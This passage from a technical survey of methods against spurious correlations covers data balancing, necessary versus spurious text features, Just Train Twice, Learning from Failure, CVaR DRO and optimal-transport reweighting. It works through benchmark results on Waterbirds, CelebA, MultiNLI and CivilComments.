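Here P*(+ | e) is the rate of positive decisions at that value of e, averaged over the two populations. Suppose the positive decision is a high salary and the acceptable variable is working hours. 60% of men and 40% of women work long hours, and, averaged over men and women, 50% of those with long hours and 20% of the others earn a high salary. Working hours then explain 0.2 · 50 − 0.2 · 20 = 6 percentage points of the difference between men and women. If the whole difference is 10 points, the balancing weights remove all 10, though only 4 are unexplained. Computing the weights separately for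 long and short hours would leave roughly the 6 explained points in place. Someone still has to decide which variables are acceptable, and the answer depends on the field.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

In text, the attribute can be part of what determines the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts two features that researchers have called spurious. A review that names Spielberg may be positive more often than others, but replacing his name with another doesn't change the verdict. Negation, however, can change the label. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" only because of the word "not".

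Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from causal theory. Here a is the feature, c is the rest of the text, and Y(A = a) is the label the example would have if it contained a.

- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(A ≠ a) ≠ y | A = a, c, Y = y). Given an example with the feature and the label y, it is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place.
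- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(A = a) = y | A ≠ a, c, Y ≠ y). Given an example with neither the feature nor the label y, it is the chance that inserting the feature would produce that label.

In the sentence pair, replacing "not" with "soon", "surely" or "also" removes the contradiction, so the probability of necessity is close to one. Putting "not" back restores the contradiction, so the word is also sufficient in this context. But if the premise were only "The differential is large", then "The differential will not grow" would neither follow from it nor contradict it. The probability of sufficiency, averaged over many contexts, is therefore low. Necessity also varies with context. If the premise describes a happy woman and the second sentence has her angrily remarking that something will not work, the two sentences still contradict each other without the "not".

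Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient to determine the label. They acknowledge that this may make every feature of language spurious, so it is more useful to distinguish features with low necessity, which are irrelevant to the label, from those with high necessity, which a reader must use to label the example correctly. To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labeled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (the two sentences sharing most of their words) and 0 for punctuation. The first two values are rough because there were so few examples, but they are clearly higher than the value for punctuation.

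A single feature can also have both a real and an accidental link to the label. In MultiNLI, negation words accompany contradictions partly because of what they mean, and partly because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction. Balancing cannot remove the accidental link while keeping the real one.

#### What a model learns from balanced text

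A feature can be independent of the label and still be needed to predict it. Joshi and colleagues show this with an artificial task. Each input is a sequence of ten integers, and the label depends on whether the first two are equal, but a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses the label. If half of the sequences with a 2 and half of those without one start with an equal pair, then a 2 is equally common under both labels. The data are already balanced, so reweighting gives every example a weight of one, but no model can solve the task without checking for a 2.

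Small networks trained on this task clearly represented whether a 2 was present, no matter how weakly its presence correlated with the label. In a second version of the task, where the 2 had no effect on the label, this representation became less clear as the correlation weakened.

The same contrast appeared in RoBERTa after training on MultiNLI. To create an irrelevant feature, Joshi and colleagues edited the data so that a quarter of the pairs ended in "!!" and 90% of those were neutral. They measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the network's representation, using a score called compression (higher means easier). Subsampling to balance the data reduced the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but barely changed it for lexical overlap (3.5 to 3.6) and left it at 2.6 for negation.

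Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from the representation lowered accuracy. They repeatedly identified the directions from which a linear classifier could read the feature and projected them out. By the time they had removed most of the information about lexical overlap, accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Removing the punctuation feature had no significant effect on accuracy.

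In another experiment, they made all labels equally common among high-overlap pairs, trained the model only on those, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially where the second sentence followed from the first. When they used "!!" as the attribute instead of overlap, the model performed similarly on pairs with and without it. The overlap result is limited evidence against balancing, since the training data contained no low-overlap pairs. It does show that the two kinds of pair require different skills: recognising synonyms for high-overlap pairs, and background knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold, for low-overlap ones. Weighting groups equally cannot guarantee equal accuracy if one group is harder.

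A model trained on balanced text may still depend on negation, as any competent reader does. This is a flaw only if the model ignores the rest of the sentence, for example by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not". Balancing makes that rule less useful during training and gives more weight to rare constructions such as double negation, but there may be too few of those to learn from.

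Testing for the fault is also harder than with an irrelevant feature. Testers can replace Spielberg with another director and check that the prediction stays the same, but removing a "not" should change it. They can instead keep the feature and vary the rest, but the new examples may be harder for other reasons. On sentence pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time on examples from MultiNLI and 56.2% on HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. The lower figure may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

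### Accidental links that balancing does not remove cleanly

Even when the link between the attribute and the label is purely spurious, balancing can fail, depending on how the data arise. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, added coloured noise to pictures of handwritten digits, so that the colour predicted whether the digit was small or large. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on test data without the link from 38.0% to 83.6%. But when the colour depended on the digit as well as on the balanced attribute, it still predicted the label after balancing, and worst-group accuracy was zero.

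Balancing also causes difficulty when the input determines the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, regardless of the attribute. Readers find 90% of the well-written and 70% of the badly written reviews helpful when the attribute has one value, but only 30% and 10% when it has the other. Balancing gives less weight to helpful reviews with the first value, and most of those are well written. This creates a link between attribute and quality, because in the weighted data 41% of reviews with the first value are well written, against 59% with the second. The attribute also remains slightly informative about the label, since 69% of well-written reviews with the first value are helpful, against 63% with the second.

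Schrouff and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews in which they had altered common words to mark the attribute. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% on data without the link. But when they added a penalty that makes predictions independent of the attribute, models trained on the original data generally did better than models trained on balanced data. They advise against balancing by default and recommend first working out what causes what.

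### Whether the link will persist

Before balancing, one can ask whether the link between the attribute and the true label would persist where the model will be used. Answering this requires specifying the place, because a pattern may hold in another city but fail on another continent. Bell and Wang found that 44% of the 287 papers they surveyed call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize, but researchers rarely specify which data it should generalize to.

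If the link between the attribute and the label would disappear, or could change in unknown ways, independence is a sensible target. If the link would persist because the attribute helps determine the label, as negation does, the model should keep using the attribute and needs more examples of the rare combinations. If it would persist because prevalence really differs between populations, some people will lose a correct prediction when the link is removed, and error rates for each population will show which groups are affected.

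If the correlation would persist in a weaker form, one can put the expected proportion of each group into the numerator of the weight instead of p(y) p(a). For example, a wildlife camera in a forest will record some waterbirds, but fewer than a camera at a lake. If waterbirds make up 5% of the birds the forest camera photographs, and land backgrounds are as common as in the training set, each waterbird on land should get a weight of about 3.2. Making the label and background independent would give it a weight of 14.7.

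## Training again on the first model's errors

Balancing weights require the spurious attribute of every training example, or a good estimate of it. Just Train Twice replaces that information with the mistakes of a deliberately limited first model. The method of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train an identification model on the training set by ERM, and stop after T epochs (passes through the data).
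2. Apply this model to the same training set and collect the error set E, which contains every example it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example. The number λ is the upweight factor.
4. Train a final model from the start on the new set, again by ERM.

The final model therefore minimizes

λ · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the examples in E + Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over all other examples.

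With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues choose the T and λ that give the final model the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so they still need group labels for that set. The best values differed widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Epochs for the identification model (T) | Upweight factor (λ) | Maximum epochs for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 300 |
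| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The weighting on Waterbirds is extreme. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for waterbirds on land imply an error set of about 257 pictures. With 100 copies of each, these pictures make up 85% of the new training set, and the effective sample size drops to about 355, compared with 1,190 for the balancing weights. If the errors were exactly the conflicting pictures, a factor of about 19 would match the propensities, but Liu and colleagues chose 100 because it worked best on the validation set.

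### Why the first model has to be limited

If the first model memorizes the training set, its error set is empty and the second round of training repeats the first. The first round therefore has to stop while the model still relies on the spurious attribute.

If a network learns the spurious attribute first, there is a point in training when its errors fall mostly on the examples that conflict with that attribute. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning from Failure*, using handwritten digits coloured so that 99% of the training pictures of each digit shared one colour. The loss on pictures with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the other pictures rose at first, and began to fall only when the network had almost finished learning the usual ones. On test pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, the trained network recognised 50.3% of digits,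 compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation.

Which feature a network learns first depends on which is easier to learn. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the spurious attribute, the correlation barely affected accuracy, which was 99.97% with it and 100% without it. The losses on aligned and conflicting pictures were also almost indistinguishable during training. In such a case, a first model's errors would be of little use for detecting the correlation, but there would also be little to correct.

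On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. After too few epochs, the identification model has presumably not learned the background well enough for its errors to be informative, and after too many, it has begun to fit the conflicting pictures too.

Regularization also limits how closely the identification model fits the training data, because that model uses the same learning rate and penalty on large parameters as the final model. On Waterbirds, tuning selected a learning rate 100 times lower than the ERM baseline's and a penalty 10,000 times stronger. With these settings, a model fits the data much less in sixty epochs than the ERM baseline does.

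### Earlier methods for language

Language researchers had already used weak first models, which they limited in other ways. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) restricted the amount of data. In a preliminary experiment, they added a code for the label, correct in most cases, to 30% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Early in training, BERT classified nearly all test pairs correctly when the code was correct and incorrectly when it was wrong, because it had learned to read the code before it learned much about the sentences.

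For the actual method, they trained BERT for three epochs on 2,000 of the roughly 392,000 pairs in the MultiNLI training data, then applied it to the rest, whose labels it could not have memorized. When the main model trains, each of these pairs gets the weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label. A pair that the first model classifies correctly with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05.

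Utama and colleagues chose the number of examples and epochs without any information about the spurious attribute. They looked for a first model that was right on 60% to 70% of the unseen training pairs and made more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. The second condition rules out a model whose training stopped very early. Such a model's probabilities are close to a random guess, so all examples would get similar weights.

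The weights raised accuracy on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, from 61.5% to 68.6%, averaged over five runs. Weights from a hand-built model of word overlap had reached 69.2%, so not specifying the attribute in advance reduced accuracy only slightly. The drawback was clearer on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same. On PAWS, a test set of questions with nearly the same words, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 17.6 to 69.9 for pairs with different meanings but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 for pairs with the same meaning.

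Such weights leave many examples with almost no influence, so Utama and colleagues tried making the weights more equal as training went on. Making them moderately more equal kept most of the gain on PAWS, but when the weights became fully equal by the end, performance fell back to the level of ordinary training. The main model evidently went back to using the shortcut once the aligned examples regained their influence.

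Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used a simpler network as the first model. One version averages each sentence's word vectors, so it cannot use word order. They trained it for five epochs and collected the examples that it never classified correctly, or classified correctly and later got wrong. MultiNLI had 63,390 of these "forgettable" examples, 16% of the training data. They then trained BERT for three epochs on all the data and three more on the forgettable examples alone.

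Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples gave only 63.6% on HANS, so extra training alone explains little of the gain. Training on BERT's own forgettable examples gave 68.9%, slightly less than training on the simpler network's. But BERT had only 17,748 forgettable examples, so the difference could be due to the number of examples, their kind, or both.

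In 2021, Sanh and colleagues also reduced the capacity of the first model. According to *Less is Better* (2022), they used TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, to find the biased features.

### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train the two models side by side and limit the first by changing its loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. They replace it with generalized cross-entropy,

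(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1,

which approaches −log p as q goes to zero. Its gradient, the direction and size of the update that an example causes, is p^q times the gradient of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an example whose correct label has probability 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, while one with probability 0.01 keeps only 10%. The model mostly learns from examples it already gets right, so an early preference for the colour over the digit grows stronger.

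The second model trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) on the same small batches, and each example has the weight

W = CE(biased model) / (CE(biased model) + CE(corrected model)).

Suppose the biased model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 of being a waterbird, and the corrected model gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.81. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. Under this formula, every example's weight varies between zero and one throughout training. Just Train Twice instead leaves correctly classified examples at a weight of one and multiplies the weights of misclassified ones.

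On the coloured digits, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on test pictures in which colour was not correlated with the digit. Group DRO reached 71.3%, even though it used the colour of every training picture. However, these figures are averages over all groups, while group DRO is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested the network on the same actions in other places. The method raised accuracy on this test from 51.9% to 63.0%.

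The special loss was essential. When the biased model was trained with plain cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the digits was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training. A network trained with plain cross-entropy also learns part of the core feature. It classified about half of the conflicting pictures correctly, whereas the intentionally biased network was close to random guessing on them. As a result, its losses do not separate aligned from conflicting examples well enough to provide useful weights.

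### Always weighting the highest losses

Another approach does without a first model and gives all the weight to the examples with the highest loss at the moment. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst-off share α of the examples. CVaR DRO chooses θ to minimize

max over w of Σ w_i · ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i), where the weights w_i sum to one and none exceeds 1/(αn).

The weighted loss reaches its maximum when the αn examples with the highest loss each get a weight of 1/(αn) and the rest get zero. A group that makes up at least a share α of the training data can't have an average loss above this maximum. Minimizing CVaR therefore limits the average loss of every such group, even if nobody knows what the groups are. The drawback is that the highest-loss examples may come from any group, and may include ambiguous or mislabeled examples from the largest one.

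Finding the highest losses exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset before every update. Levy, Carmon and colleagues developed algorithms that work with small batches in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). They proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed does not grow with the size of the training set or the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues adapted this work for their comparison, although the proof does not cover neural networks.

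### The results of 2021

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the four standard benchmarks and tuned all of them for worst-group accuracy. They took the group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from earlier work. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses training group labels) |
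|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

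Just Train Twice had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets among methods that don't use group labels for the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than ERM's, though later comparisons found smaller gains. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points below the best on each dataset, with a mean gap of 4.2 points.

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, but the share varied widely by dataset: 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Another version of the paper's abstract gives 85%, which does not match the table. The CivilComments result is weak evidence that training again on the errors helps, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there.

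The two rival methods may have been at a disadvantage on some datasets. The loss that CVaR DRO minimizes is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the smallest group's loss only if α is no larger than that group's share of the data. That share is 1.2% on Waterbirds, but the smallest α that Liu and colleagues tried there was 10%. On CelebA they did try the smallest group's share, and it was the best value. For Learning from Failure on CivilComments, tuning selected q = 0.00001, which makes the model that is meant to be biased an ordinary one, so the method's worst-group accuracy of 58.8% was close to the 57.4% of ERM.

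### Fixed and moving error sets

CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice both give more weight to examples with a high loss, but Just Train Twice selects them only once. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explains why the two methods perform differently. On Waterbirds, they trained the identification model for 50 epochs. Then, while training the final model, they repeatedly replaced the error set with that model's current errors. They retuned the settings for each interval between updates.

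| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| No updates (standard method) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed is critical, at least on Waterbirds, but their figures only show harm from frequent updates. Updating the set every 10 or 20 epochs did a lot of harm, but updating it every 30 epochs made no difference to accuracy on the worst group, and updating it every 50 gave a result 1.9 points better than never updating. They report no variation between runs, so this gain may be due to chance.

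A likely reason for the harm is that updating the error set undoes the effect of the reweighting. Once the final model has learned the heavily weighted waterbirds on land, they are no longer errors, so they lose their extra weight at the next update. Other examples take their place, and the background becomes a useful predictor again. With longer intervals between updates, the model has more time to learn the bird itself before the weights change. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know the reason and leave it as a question for theory.

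Such swings did occur in CVaR DRO. On Waterbirds, its best α was 20%, which selected the 959 pictures with the highest loss. Even if this set contained all 56 waterbirds on land, they would make up only 6% of it, and at some points in training it contained as few as a fifth of them. The fixed error set contained nearly 90% of them. On CelebA, the best α selected only as many pictures as there are blond men in the training set, and only 13% of the blond men were among them. On MultiNLI, accuracy was lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word, and their share of the highest-loss examples fell steadily during training.

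Learning from Failure also recalculates its weights at every step, but it did better than CVaR DRO on three of the four datasets, possibly because half of its weight formula comes from a model that never trains on the weighted data. An example can therefore keep a high weight after the corrected model has learned it, as long as the biased model still gets it wrong.

### Weights from optimal transport

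More recent work keeps the weighted loss but finds the weights without using a first model's errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the training data with a small reference set with the desired composition. On Waterbirds, the reference set consists of the 599 conflicting pictures in the validation set: 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.

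Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the training examples are like equal piles of sand, and the reference examples are like holes to fill. The cost of moving sand from a pile to a hole is the squared distance between the two examples in the feature space of a network pretrained on other images. Jo and colleagues allow movement only between examples with the same label. Otherwise, a landbird on water might count as close to a waterbird on water because their backgrounds are similar.

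The solution assigns each training example i a number f_i, its dual potential, which measures how the total transport cost would change if that example had slightly more weight. The potential is high where the training set has more examples than can be matched to nearby reference examples. For example, the 1,057 waterbirds on water must all be matched to reference pictures with a land background, so giving them more weight raises the transport cost considerably. The potential is low for waterbirds on land, which are already close to the reference pictures they are matched to.

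To turn potentials into weights w_i that sum to one, Jo and colleagues minimize

Σ f_i · w_i + τ · KL(w, uniform weights).

The first term favours examples with a low potential. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal, to stop all the weight from going to a few examples. The minimum is at

w_i = exp(−f_i / τ) / Σ exp(−f_j / τ), summed over all training examples j.

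If two examples differ in potential by τ, the one with the lower potential gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. Jo and colleagues then rescale the weights so that each label has the same total weight, cap the largest, and train a single model on examples drawn in proportion to their weights. Once the features are available, computing the potentials takes less than five seconds even for the largest dataset they used.

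On Waterbirds, the average weight is 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. Bird and background are still correlated after weighting, with waterbirds making up about 34% of the pictures on land and 63% of those on water. Guessing the bird from the background alone would therefore be right 64% of the time. Unlike weights from group counts, these weights also vary within each group, so a waterbird on water gets more weight if some land is visible in the picture.

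Worst-group accuracy was still about as high as with group DRO. The table shows the main results from Jo and colleagues, who took most of the figures for other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Optimal transport weights | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO (uses training group labels) | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |

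Optimal transport has a large lead over Just Train Twice on the two image datasets, but it uses the validation labels to build its weights as well as to choose its settings. Just Train Twice uses them only to choose its settings. The extra use is a considerable advantage, because the Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

Other recent methods that use validation group labels come much closer. LEIA, a 2026 method that adjusts a classifier's outputs in the directions where its errors concentrate, reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and was ahead on CivilComments with 72.9%. On CelebA, the best competing method reached 89.8%, and the 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation between that method's runs.

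Two further experiments on Waterbirds show how much the method depends on the reference set. With only a tenth of it, about 60 pictures, worst-group accuracy was still 89.8%. When Jo and colleagues used the whole validation set, without group labels, and chose the settings by average accuracy, it was 89.3%. They point out that this validation set covers the groups fairly evenly. It contains equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water, so even without group labels it already has the desired balance within each kind of bird. A validation set as skewed as the training data would not have this balance.

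Similarity to the reference pictures is not enough. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on each training picture's distance to its nearest reference pictures, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.7%. With such weights, any number of training pictures close to the same few reference pictures can all get a high weight. In optimal transport, each reference picture can be matched to only a limited share of the training pictures, so a crowded region gets less weight even if it is close to the reference set.

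A mislabeled example is less likely to get extra weight here, because the weights don't depend on a model's errors. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it has a high potential and a low weight. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds at random, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.4%. They quote a fall from 84.6% to 56.5% for Just Train Twice at the same noise level.

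## Whether the errors fall on the examples that break the correlation

Just Train Twice relies on the first model's errors falling mainly on examples that break the correlation. Liu and colleagues expect this because a network of limited complexity tends to fit the groups where an easily learned correlation holds, but not the others.

Even so, the error set may contain many aligned examples, simply because there are so many of them. Let π be the share of conflicting examples in the training data, r the share of them that the first model gets wrong, and f the share of aligned examples that it gets wrong. Conflicting examples then make up

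πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

of the error set. In Waterbirds π is 5%, so a model that misclassified every conflicting picture and only 5% of the aligned ones would produce an error set that was nearly half aligned.

### What the error sets contain

To see which examples the method selects, Liu and colleagues compared the error sets with the group labels. The worst group is the one on which ERM has the lowest test accuracy. Recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group. The last column can be calculated from the other figures and the group sizes.

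| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Approximate size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 257 (5% of the data) |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 14,000 (9%) |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 60,000 (29%) |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 30,400 (11%) |

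Recall is high, but it has to be compared with the size of the error set. On MultiNLI, the error set is 29% of the training data. A random sample of that size would contain about 29% of the worst group, and the error set contains only about twice that share.

Liu and colleagues also report the enrichment of each group, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. From these figures one can reconstruct the Waterbirds error set approximately. (The published values are rounded, so the counts add up to 258 instead of 257.)

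| Group | Training pictures | Enrichment | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 38% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |

Over half of the pictures in the error set are aligned, and almost all of these show waterbirds on water. A model that used only the background would classify them all correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance causes these errors, since only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds and the identification model may therefore favour "landbird" when uncertain. This tendency would also explain why the model correctly classifies 62% of the landbirds on water, even though water is the typical background for waterbirds.

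The rarer class has an even larger effect on CelebA. Blond women, an aligned group, have an enrichment of 5.42 and make up about three quarters of the error set. Using 50 copies of each error raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to about 72%. Blond women still outnumber blond men by about 8 to 1, down from 16.5 to 1.

On CivilComments, the errors carry almost no information about the spurious attribute. Toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5 whichever of the eight identities they mention, while no group of non-toxic comments exceeds 0.09. The error set is also almost exactly as large as the toxic class, which has 30,515 comments. The identification model evidently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so upweighting its errors is close to upweighting the toxic class.

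MultiNLI fits the premise poorly in a different way. Neutral pairs with a negation word have an enrichment of 2.2. The smallest group, pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first, has an enrichment of only 1.14, less than the 1.35 for contradictions without negation. Of the four datasets, only Waterbirds has strong enrichment in every group that breaks the correlation.

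### How repeating the errors changes Waterbirds

Upweighting an imperfect error set can still weaken the link between background and bird type. With the upweight factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds, the upweighted training set contains roughly 3,900 landbirds on land, 7,000 landbirds on water, 4,900 waterbirds on land and 14,500 waterbirds on water.

| Copies of each error | Waterbirds among pictures on land | Waterbirds among pictures on water |
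|---|---|---|
| 1 (original data) | 1.6% | 85% |
| 19 | 21% | 71% |
| 100 | 56% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 66% |

In the original data, the odds that a picture shows a waterbird are about 360 times higher on water than on land. With 100 copies, they are only 1.6 times higher, and "waterbird" is the more likely label on both backgrounds.

A factor of 19 would be right if the error set contained exactly the conflicting pictures. Here it leaves much of the link between background and bird type in place, because the error set is missing most landbirds on water and includes many aligned waterbirds. A factor of 1,000 would reverse the link, so that a land background predicted a waterbird. Choosing the factor with the validation group labels therefore makes up for some of the error set's mistakes.

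In the first of two experiments on which features of the error set matter, Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the set, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%. They conclude that it helps to give extra weight to aligned examples of the rare class. The drop may also have occurred because the correlation reversed. If the upweighting factor stayed at 100, waterbirds would make up 56% of the pictures on land but only 13% of those on water, so a land background would now predict a waterbird.

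The second experiment replaced each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%, which suggests that the mix of groups matters much more than the choice of pictures within each group. For waterbirds on land, however, the test could hardly have shown a difference, because any two selections of 49 from the same 56 pictures have at least 42 in common.

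In a related test, Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned pictures in the error set with randomly chosen aligned pictures, and worst-group accuracy fell considerably. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because the replacement also changes the mix of groups. Most aligned pictures show landbirds on land, so a random selection of 140 would include about 32 waterbirds on water instead of 136. Waterbirds would then make up about 30% of the repeated data instead of 64%. Replacing the conflicting pictures with random conflicting ones changes the mix less, and accuracy fell only slightly.

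Finding exactly the conflicting examples is not enough either. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight all conflicting examples and no others, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% of Just Train Twice. In CelebA, the conflicting examples include the 71,629 women who are not blond, so repeating all conflicting examples makes blond people even rarer. With 50 copies of each, the share of blond people would fall from 15% to 2.5%. On Waterbirds, a single upweighting factor can remove the link with the background, but waterbirds still make up only 23% of the data. Part of the success of Just Train Twice on these two datasets thus comes from errors on examples that follow the correlation.

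### Wrong labels

If an annotator mislabels a landbird on land as a waterbird, that example also joins the error set, because a model that relies on the background predicts "landbird".

Because conflicting examples are rare, mislabeled examples can outnumber them even when the rate of wrong labels is modest. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random and the first model used only the background, it would get about 670 pictures wrong. About 455 of these would be mislabeled, and only 216 would be correctly labeled conflicting pictures. With 30% of the labels flipped, 89% of the error set would be mislabeled. Most of the mislabeled pictures would be landbirds on land, so the second round of training would teach the final model to classify them as waterbirds.

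Jo and colleagues compared several methods at these noise levels, including their own, which derives weights from optimal transport, and two designed for noisy labels. KNN-RAD first corrects each label using similar examples, then retrains the last layer of the network. END uses the model's uncertainty to find examples that are probably free of spurious cues, and repeats those examples. The figures for END and Just Train Twice come from a 2022 paper by Oh and colleagues, so the settings may differ from those of the other methods.

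| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Optimal transport weights | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice fell from 82.2% to 74.8% when 10% of the labels were flipped and to 24.5% when 20% were, although the standard deviation between runs at 20% was 36 points. Group DRO also does badly, because knowing the background does not help when the label is wrong. With 10% noise, about 350 of the 400 pictures labelled as waterbirds on land are really landbirds.

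Label noise is less harmful if it does not collect in the error set. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label and 25% of the labels are wrong by design. Just Train Twice still reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% there, compared with 3.4% for ERM and 73.1% for group DRO. This is probably because, in the original recipe, the dataset's designers flipped the labels first and then chose each colour to match the resulting label. A model that relies on colour is then wrong equally often on correct and incorrect labels, so the error set is no noisier than the rest of the data. Annotators' occasional mistakes on ordinary pictures are more like the flipped labels in Waterbirds.

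Jo and colleagues also confined the noise to the conflicting groups. When they raised the share of wrong labels in these groups from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds, presumably because an example's neighbours were then often mislabeled too. Optimal transport weights fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. The study did not run Just Train Twice in this test, but such noise would affect it differently, by making it miss examples it needs to upweight. A model that relies on the background would predict "landbird" for a waterbird on land, so if the label is also "landbird", the example would not count as an error. At 60% noise, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land would still have the correct label.

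### Removing outliers from the error set

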